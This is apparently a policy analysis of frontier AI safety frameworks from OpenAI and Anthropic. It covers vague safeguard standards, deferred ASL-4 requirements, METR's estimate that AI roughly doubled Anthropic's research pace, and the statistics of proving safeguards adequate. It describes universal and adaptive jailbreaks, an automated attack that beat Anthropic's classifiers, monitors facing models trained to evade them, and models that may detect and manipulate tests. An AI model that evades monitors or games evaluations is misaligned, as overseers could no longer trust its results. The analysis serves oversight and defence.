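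### Are the safeguards vaguer than the triggers?

Critics of these frameworks often say that companies describe the dangers in detail but the safeguards only in general terms. One way to test this is to ask whether two informed readers with the same evidence could disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, and then whether they could disagree about whether the developer has met the requirement.

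| Threshold | Trigger | Could readers disagree? | Requirement | Could readers disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | The model gives novices "meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Yes, about how much help is meaningful | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, about how much risk may remain and what evidence counts |
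| Anthropic, misaligned systems | People rely heavily on AI that has extensive access and moderate ability to act alone and deceive, so that sabotage leading to catastrophe is plausible | Yes, about almost every term | A strong argument that AI will not carry out such sabotage | Yes, about what makes the argument strong |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Yes, but mainly about how to measure progress and its cause | Strong arguments covering users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves, with security near SL4 | Yes, about every argument, though less about SL4 |

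The criticism is most accurate for automated research. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. Anthropic gives no comparable example of an argument that would be just strong enough.

For biology, the rule doesn't define how capable a model must be to trigger it or how well the safeguards must then work. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI's trigger could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them. With the 1,000 attackers in the invented example, the first model would lead to one success in ten years and the second to 1,000 a year. Still, researchers could test capability by giving the model to one group of novices and ordinary tools to another,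 and would then only have to argue about how large the difference must be. Resistance to attack is harder to measure, partly because they would first have to agree on which attackers to imitate, with what skills and for how long.

For misaligned systems, the criticism fails, because the trigger is about as vague as the requirement.

Even a numerical trigger is not always checkable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), which proposes limits on superintelligence, would base its capability thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.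 OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Developers can also settle some doubts about whether a model has reached a threshold by collecting more evidence. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and readers could disagree about what "many" and "hardened" mean. The first tests of Astra were inconclusive, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but after more tests OpenAI decided that the model had reached this threshold.

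Vagueness also does less harm in a trigger than in a standard for safeguards. A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as OpenAI began to do with Astra while testing was still under way. If the developer cannot tell whether those safeguards are enough, the cautious choice is to hold the model back or restrict it severely, which is far more disruptive.

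### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria based on practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that had rated AI companies before. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see where they disagree.

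Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, which includes safeguards | 21% | 54% |
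| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The row on risk treatment shows that companies could describe their safeguards much better without inventing anything new. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them, and often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. For loss of control, most companies describe research they would like to do. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

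The median score for safeguards is slightly higher than the median for analysis and evaluation, the area in which a company should state its thresholds, so these scores do not show that safeguards are vaguer than triggers. But analysis and evaluation also covers how much risk a company will accept and how well its safeguards must work, and "sufficiently minimize" gives no number for either. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept.

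The scoring gives a company credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. It also treats specifying safeguards in advance as good practice, so a company that deliberately chose flexibility scores lower. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the 34% applies to an earlier version.

### Why companies avoid lists

Lists of required safeguards go out of date. If a rule required a particular filter, a company would have to keep running it after attackers had learned to beat it, and would get no credit for building a better one. Even general documents age quickly in this field. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of the text dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

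Attackers also adapt, because people who want a jailbreak study filters for weaknesses. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not guaranteeing that it will always meet its own recommendation on known weapons. Published details could help attackers, so both companies reserve the right to leave out information for safety reasons. Anthropic at least promises to say when it has left something out.

All of this is a much stronger argument against publishing a list of measures than against publishing the result the measures have to achieve. Suppose a company promised that no more than one in 100 skilled attackers would get through its filter in 50 hours. The promise would still make sense after the company replaced the filter, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it about how the filter worked. Because attackers adapt, the company would have reason to repeat the test every few months.

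A better reply from companies is that nobody yet knows the right number. A precise rule can also miss its purpose. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that steady progress would not count if AI were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It also acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to apply.

But Anthropic published that threshold, then publicly corrected faults in it and noted what had changed. It could do the same with a pass mark for safeguards. The reluctance may also have a legal cause. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate.

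### When outcome standards work

Other industries have tried all three kinds of standard, and researchers have studied when each works best. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that regulators should prescribe outcomes when they can assess them at a reasonable cost. If they can't, but companies are similar enough for one measure to work at all of them, regulators should prescribe that measure. If outcomes are hard to assess and companies differ, it may be best to require each company to analyse its own risks and plan its own controls. Food safety regulation often works this way, and an argument-based standard for AI is similar.

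An outcome standard can fail when the result takes years to appear, as happened in New Zealand. The country's building code of the early 1990s required walls to keep out damaging water but left builders free to choose how. Many used new kinds of cladding over untreated timber. The houses looked fine when inspectors approved them, but tens of thousands later began to rot.

Even an outcome that is easy to measure can mislead if the test differs from real use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI developers may have the same problem even if their engineers are honest, since Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

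On this evidence, frontier AI needs a mix of standards. An outcome standard suits jailbreaks reasonably well, because a company can hire people to attack its filters and count how often they succeed. Theft of a model's weights is too rare to count, but every developer benefits from basic precautions such as two-person approval, and an auditor can check them easily, so a list of required precautions makes sense as a minimum. Nobody has a reliable way to measure misalignment or a proven set of measures against it, so the best available standard may be to require an argument that the model is safe. Reviewers need to be most sceptical here, because this standard is the easiest to satisfy with good writing.

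### Wordings that outsiders could check

A requirement is easier to check if the developer specifies the attacker, how much effort the attacker may spend and the highest acceptable success rate. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented, and a developer would need to justify its own.

| Current wording | A more checkable wording |
|---|---|
| Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse (OpenAI) | Of 100 hired testers with biology degrees, each spending 50 hours on the public product, at most one gets correct answers to most of a secret set of dangerous questions |
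| Jailbreaks cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around the measures (Anthropic) | No jailbreak still works seven days after the company first learns of it |
| Monitors stop users before an "unacceptable scale of harm" (OpenAI) | Staff close 95% of test attackers' accounts within 24 hours of the first forbidden answer |
| "Precautions against opportunistic theft" (Anthropic) | A professional hacking team with $1 million and six months fails to copy the weights |
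| Monitors catch harmful actions with "a high recall rate" (OpenAI) | Monitors catch at least 99 of 100 sabotage attempts by a model that testers have trained to evade them |

People could still argue about whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers, or whether the secret questions covered the hardest steps in making a weapon. But they would be arguing about a particular test, and could propose a better one.

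The developer would also have to allow for chance. One success among 100 testers is compatible with a true success rate as high as nearly 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, the developer would need about 300 testers and no successes. Hiring 300 people with biology degrees for 50 hours each would be expensive, but a developer that can afford to train a frontier model could probably afford it.

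Some improvements would take almost no effort. Stein-Perlman suggests that a company could name the attack it asked competent testers to try and report that they failed. It could publish the pass mark before the test and the score afterwards, while keeping the questions and the successful jailbreaks secret. If it later raised the permitted success rate for attacks from 1% to 5%, everyone could see the change and ask why.

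## Leaving the safeguards for higher levels undefined

A developer can also use *deferral*, naming a higher capability level now and promising to define the safeguards when its models come near that level. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, described the ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards in detail, but Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and everything above it "largely undefined". OpenAI did something similar with its Critical level.

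### The case for waiting

A developer can't plan a good defence against a threat it doesn't understand yet. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chatbots. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A list of safeguards written in 2023 for the models of 2026 would probably have covered chat filters at length and hardly mentioned models that break out of test environments.

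Developers can misjudge a threat even when it is close. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold because of this kind of speed-up.

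Defences also improve. Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet ASL-3, so the standard came before the technology. But its engineers knew what result they had to achieve for ASL-3, whereas ASL-4 was almost entirely undefined.

### The case against waiting

When a model is close to a threshold, its developer has already spent heavily on it, and competitors may be close behind. The people who define the safeguards at that point also have to pay for them and have little time to test alternatives.

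A company with financial commitments as large as Anthropic's would find it very expensive to write a rule that stopped its next model. In a single filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic both set a price range for its shares and told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company and its existing shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion from the offering. Anthropic also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027.

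Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the research speed-up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the company's business plan centers on AI that helps to improve itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's safety policy lists the same speed-up as a danger.

Deferring safeguards is less risky if the developer decides in advance what happens if a model reaches the higher level before they are defined. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level is to stop development in that case, which gives it a strong reason to finish defining the safeguards. Without such a rule, a developer faces no set consequence for being late.

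### The deadline that Anthropic dropped

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define each new level before its models reached the one below, so it had to define ASL-4 before it built a model that needed ASL-3.

Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025, in version 2.1, saying that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

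The March update made the triggers for stronger protection more specific. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic would add new security if a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. The complaint that companies describe dangers better than safeguards is accurate here.

Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise is sound but limited. The company could have kept a separate deadline for each threshold, for example by promising to publish the safeguards a year before it expected a model to reach that threshold.

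### Why Anthropic stopped promising to meet the higher levels alone

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the ASL-4 standards from its policy and moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It had been harder than expected to judge whether models had reached its thresholds. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models tend to appear before such studies finish. The company found it hard to persuade others to act on such unclear evidence, and it thought the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

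Anthropic also doubted that a single company could meet the higher levels on its own. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Its main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, because a pause by one developer may do little good, or even do harm, if the others carry on. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that three developers each have a third of all users. The careful one adds 1 unit of risk a year and the other two add 3 units each, for a total of 7. The total rises to 9 if the careful developer pauses and its users all switch to the others, but falls to 3 if all three developers adopt its safeguards.

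This result depends on how many users switch. If only a quarter do and the rest go without, the total falls to 6.75, so the pause makes the world slightly safer. With these numbers, a pause backfires only if more than a third of users switch. Every developer has a reason to think of itself as the careful one, but if it is only slightly better than the others and adds 2.5 units, a pause backfires only if more than five-sixths switch.

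Counting users leaves out other effects of a pause, both good and bad. Anthropic fears that a developer that falls behind would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act.

The collective-action argument is also a better reason for not *promising* the safeguards than for not *defining* them. A company can describe exactly what every developer ought to do while admitting that it won't act alone. Anthropic has partly done this by recommending security near SL4, but most of its other recommendations are that developers make "strong arguments".

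### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version replaced this with a much broader exception for competitors without equivalent safeguards. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle.

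Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic began with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and promises stronger ones if other developers adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the costs are comparable.

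The starting point matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to be true in many cases. A company that was unsure would have kept the stronger safeguards under the old policy, but it can keep the weaker ones under the new policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations these commitments do not cover, but this does not commit it to pausing.

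One procedural check applies when Anthropic goes ahead with a model mainly because other companies' models already create similar risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must then approve the Risk Report. In other cases, the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

### Was the rewrite an improvement?

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, first reacted rather negatively and then became more favourable. They compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep its commitment to pause and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would give it a reason to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which was the option they preferred. They were less troubled by the loss of the commitment than some other critics were,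 because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has defended it at length. According to GovAI, he acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause, stresses how much effort ASL-3 took, and says that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". GovAI answers that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Anthropic could also have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Other critics say the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and some of them trust its newer promises less as a result.

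One argument for the rewrite is that milder consequences should make companies more honest about crossing a threshold. If crossing it triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed. The November filing fits this argument, since Anthropic announced that it had met a serious threshold just before selling shares. But companies that sell shares to the public also face legal penalties for hiding important risks, so securities law may explain the honesty better than the new policy does. An announcement is also less useful if the company does little in response.

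### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to assess whether Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

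The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If scores used to rise 10 points a year and now rise 19, a year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
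| Earlier figure in Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Outsiders who looked only at released products would have seen much less of the speed-up.

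METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is much less certain than the change in scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff in informal polls estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and a researcher who works faster doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

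The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so this measurement cannot settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. METR also mostly compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, still wrote in a comment that thezvi quotes that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

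Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean that the public has to take much of the most important evidence on trust.

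Faster progress makes deferral harder, because the company has less time to write the rules. Suppose a developer needs a year to define, build and test its safeguards, and starts a year before its models would reach the threshold at the usual pace. If progress runs 1.9 times as fast, the models reach the threshold in just over six months. At the two ends of METR's interval, they reach it in eight months or a little over four.

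### How Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold

Anthropic changed its position quickly. In its August Risk Report it put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner compared what it then told investors in three versions of the same filing:

- **26 October:** Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold.
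- **10 November:** Anthropic had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

In the second version, Anthropic also warned that its models might improve faster than it could design, test and introduce safeguards, according to *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report relaying TechCrunch.

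Counting expected progress makes sense. Test scores show how well past research went, so a company that waits for them will learn late that it has reached a threshold. A finding based on forecasts can give it time to prepare. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had kept its forecasts out of METR's public report, along with other material. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it declared the threshold reached early, on time or late.

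### What crossing the threshold required

In its policy, Anthropic lists what it will do about automated research, but leaves much of it to its own judgment.

| Anthropic's plan | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|
| Complete "significant" research projects on unusual ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers | Which projects count, and how secure the systems have to become |
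| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, suspicious insiders and improper training | Which activities are critical, and how much the search may miss |
| Study its models' behaviour and tendencies, including by examining their internal workings and testing its own auditing methods | Which findings would be bad enough to stop a model |
| Get better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined | Whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable |
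| Publish the results in Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert | What Anthropic must do if the reviewer disagrees |

Anthropic had already met the jailbreak goal in October, well before its target date of 1 January 2027. The timing of the rest is less clear. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* takes the plan to mean that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it will have made its models harder to steal and will be monitoring all its AI development. In the table, Anthropic only writes that it "will" do these things. Anthropic can change its roadmap, although it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to meet it.

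Version 2.2 would have required more at a comparable threshold, namely at least ASL-4 security and a case covering the risks from misaligned models. If Anthropic could not provide these, the policy implied a pause. But Anthropic would still have had to define ASL-4 within months and during a share sale, which is the situation critics of deferral worry about. The rewrite avoided this problem mainly by dropping the ASL-4 requirement.

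On 5 November, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", with its position under the policy and new safety and security measures. Although Anthropic had its own list in place, it told investors on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and promised further reports. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. By the end of the month, the company had also announced a delay to its next large training run.

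The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule forcing it to, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again. In his second essay on pacing AI development, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice in time. Anthropic could answer part of this objection by naming the test results or security failures that would make it stop.

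## Why adequate safeguards are harder to prove than dangerous capabilities

A developer that has defined its safeguards still has to show that they work, which is usually harder than showing that a model needs them. If a model breaks out of a sandbox once, that proves it can. No single test can establish that safeguards are adequate, because adequacy means that no attacker within a stated budget of time, money and skill, including attackers the tester will never meet, will succeed often enough to matter.

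"Often enough to matter" allows for some failures. The limit in the invented example was 0.001 added successes a year. One success also doesn't always show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, since several thresholds require the model to help "significantly", which depends on how often it succeeds. Showing that a safeguard is adequate still takes much more testing than showing that a capability is dangerous. If a model can do a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Showing that attacks on a filter work less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

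### What 300 failed attacks show

As noted earlier, showing that the success rate is below 1% takes about 300 unsuccessful testers. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. An attempt here means a whole campaign, such as 50 hours with the product, rather than a single message. A 1% success rate would still produce about 100 successes in 10,000 real attempts.

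| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 950 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1 |

Making the claim ten times stronger takes ten times as much testing. At 50 hours each, 3,000 attempts would take 75 people a year of full-time work.

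The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose the 300 attempts came from ten teams, each trying 30 variations on one idea. If all the variations on a bad idea fail together, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

Testing safeguards is even harder because real attackers copy one another. If 10,000 attackers a year each had an independent 1% chance of success, about 100 would succeed every year. Suppose instead that no attack works in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and every attack works. The average is still 100 successes a year, but 300 test attacks in any of the other 99 years would all fail, and so would 300,000. Repeating known attacks more often doesn't help, because the testers have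 to find the jailbreak before anyone else does.

### Attackers, updates and shared weaknesses

Attackers change methods when old ones stop working. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get the two models to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted from one try to the next. A developer that tested only fixed disguises would have thought its safeguards were nearly perfect.

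Defences also change as developers retrain their filters and replace the models behind them, so a test result describes a system that may no longer exist a month later. The system in use can also differ from the one the testers attacked. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described this as the most serious item in the report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

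Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, so the gap may have created little danger. But testing how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks could not have revealed it, because the classifiers were not running on those chats.

Several layers can also fail for the same reason, like the two barriers in the chemical plant. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers in the United States and Britain found universal jailbreaks against the company's safeguards. After one discovery, Anthropic restructured its safeguards because patching that single exploit would have left the underlying weakness in place.

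Testing one layer at a time can miss weaknesses of this kind. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A good result for one component is useful, but nobody can multiply several such results into a figure for the whole system without knowing whether the components fail together.

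### Is it easier to prove that a model lacks an ability?

One could object that it is unfair to compare the easy half of capability testing, finding an ability, with the hard half of safeguard testing, ruling out a successful attack. Showing that a model is *below* a threshold also requires proving a negative, and showing that a safeguard is broken takes only one successful jailbreak.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why a clean test may mislead |
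|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | It does the task, often enough to meet the threshold | |
| The model lacks the ability | Skilled testers try hard and fail | The testers may have used the model badly |
| The safeguards are inadequate | A jailbreak that the relevant attackers could find and reuse | |
| The safeguards are adequate | Skilled attackers try hard and fail | Real attackers may be better, more numerous or later |

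Anthropic's experience supports the objection. In 2024, it admitted that some of its capability tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said this made it "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model.

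The objection is largely right, because the main asymmetry is between showing that something can happen and showing that it almost never will, and this affects capabilities as well as safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two alternative ways to argue that a model is safe from misuse, and both require proving a negative. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. If the model does have the ability, the developer needs a *red-teamed* case, which relies on evidence from attacks against the safeguards.

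Even with red-teaming, adequate safeguards are harder to prove than dangerous capabilities. Capability testers control the model, so they can switch off its filters, retrain it not to refuse and give it better tools. The model usually doesn't work against them. Safeguard testers, by contrast, have to imitate attackers of unknown number and skill who will study the defences for months. Google DeepMind suggests giving these testers advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. It also recommends keeping them separate from the people who built the defences, who may overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked in building.

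### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, which attackers they should stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that keep the other two working over time.
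3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect some of it or check it.
4. Plan regular retests, since people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirement, and let outsiders criticise the explanation.

These steps make it harder to skip something important, but a developer could follow all of them and still not know how much risk remains. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that testers could already measure how hard it was to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needed more research.

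In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that safeguards are adequate. They imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. These novices have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt takes them more than two weeks. Threat experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, paid well for success, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

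The developer tests account bans separately because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The main team keeps its accounts, but each time it would have triggered a ban, the developer increases the team's recorded time by however long a second team took to get a new account.

The measured delay then goes into a formula for risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

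Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* the damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work before they give up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t. Safeguards change p(t), because an attacker now needs more time to collect the same answers. If r answers used to take r/Q days, at Q answers a day, and getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days, then

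p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model, and the remainder is the risk the protected model adds.

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that a weapon requires 300 answers and an attacker can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 60 days. If the red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds 120 days, the attacker needs 180. Suppose also that of 1,000 attackers, 500 would work for 60 days but only five would work for 180. The safeguards then prevent 99% of the added successes. If 50 attackers would work for 180 days, the share drops to 90%, even though the safeguards and the test results are the same. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that cuts the added time to a day, nearly all 500 can finish.

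Clymer and colleagues address new jailbreaks by having the developer keep testing after release. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need time to use the answers. A developer that promises to fix such problems within one month, or else restrict access, would keep the risk below the limit. They call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too long if a user could cause the harm in a few days.

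The safety case brings all of this together as a set of claims:

- The model could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices in the way the developer has studied.
- The tests and the formula do not understate the risk.
- The developer will respond before the risk passes the limit.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

A reviewer can attack each claim separately, which is clearly better than a bare statement that testers found no serious problem, but would find that the evidence for several claims is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, including that attempts are independent, but say that a developer can choose all of them cautiously. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. In the invented example, the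 number of novices who would persist for six months makes a tenfold difference, and no red team can measure that number.

Always choosing the most pessimistic value would avoid false comfort, but Clymer and colleagues warn that it could "cry wolf" and impose unnecessary burdens. The method's main benefit may be showing which uncertain number matters most.

### What tests of the classifiers have found

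Anthropic's classifiers have had more published testing than most safeguards. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, Anthropic found that its first classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It then invited the public to attack them in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels of the challenge and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and two combined several jailbreaks.

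A company could report this result as one winning team for every 75,000 chats, which sounds excellent, or as one for every 85 participants, which sounds much worse. For a weapons threat, it probably matters more that somebody found a universal jailbreak at all.

In 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that could develop universal jailbreaks without human help, even when it could see only whether the system had blocked a message. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's classifiers, which people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking with only one complete success. It also worked against an OpenAI filter. The earlier testing was evidence about human attackers at that time, but it didn't show how well the classifiers would resist automated ones. UK AISI works with companies to fix such weaknesses before criminals find them, so the same attack may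 no longer work.

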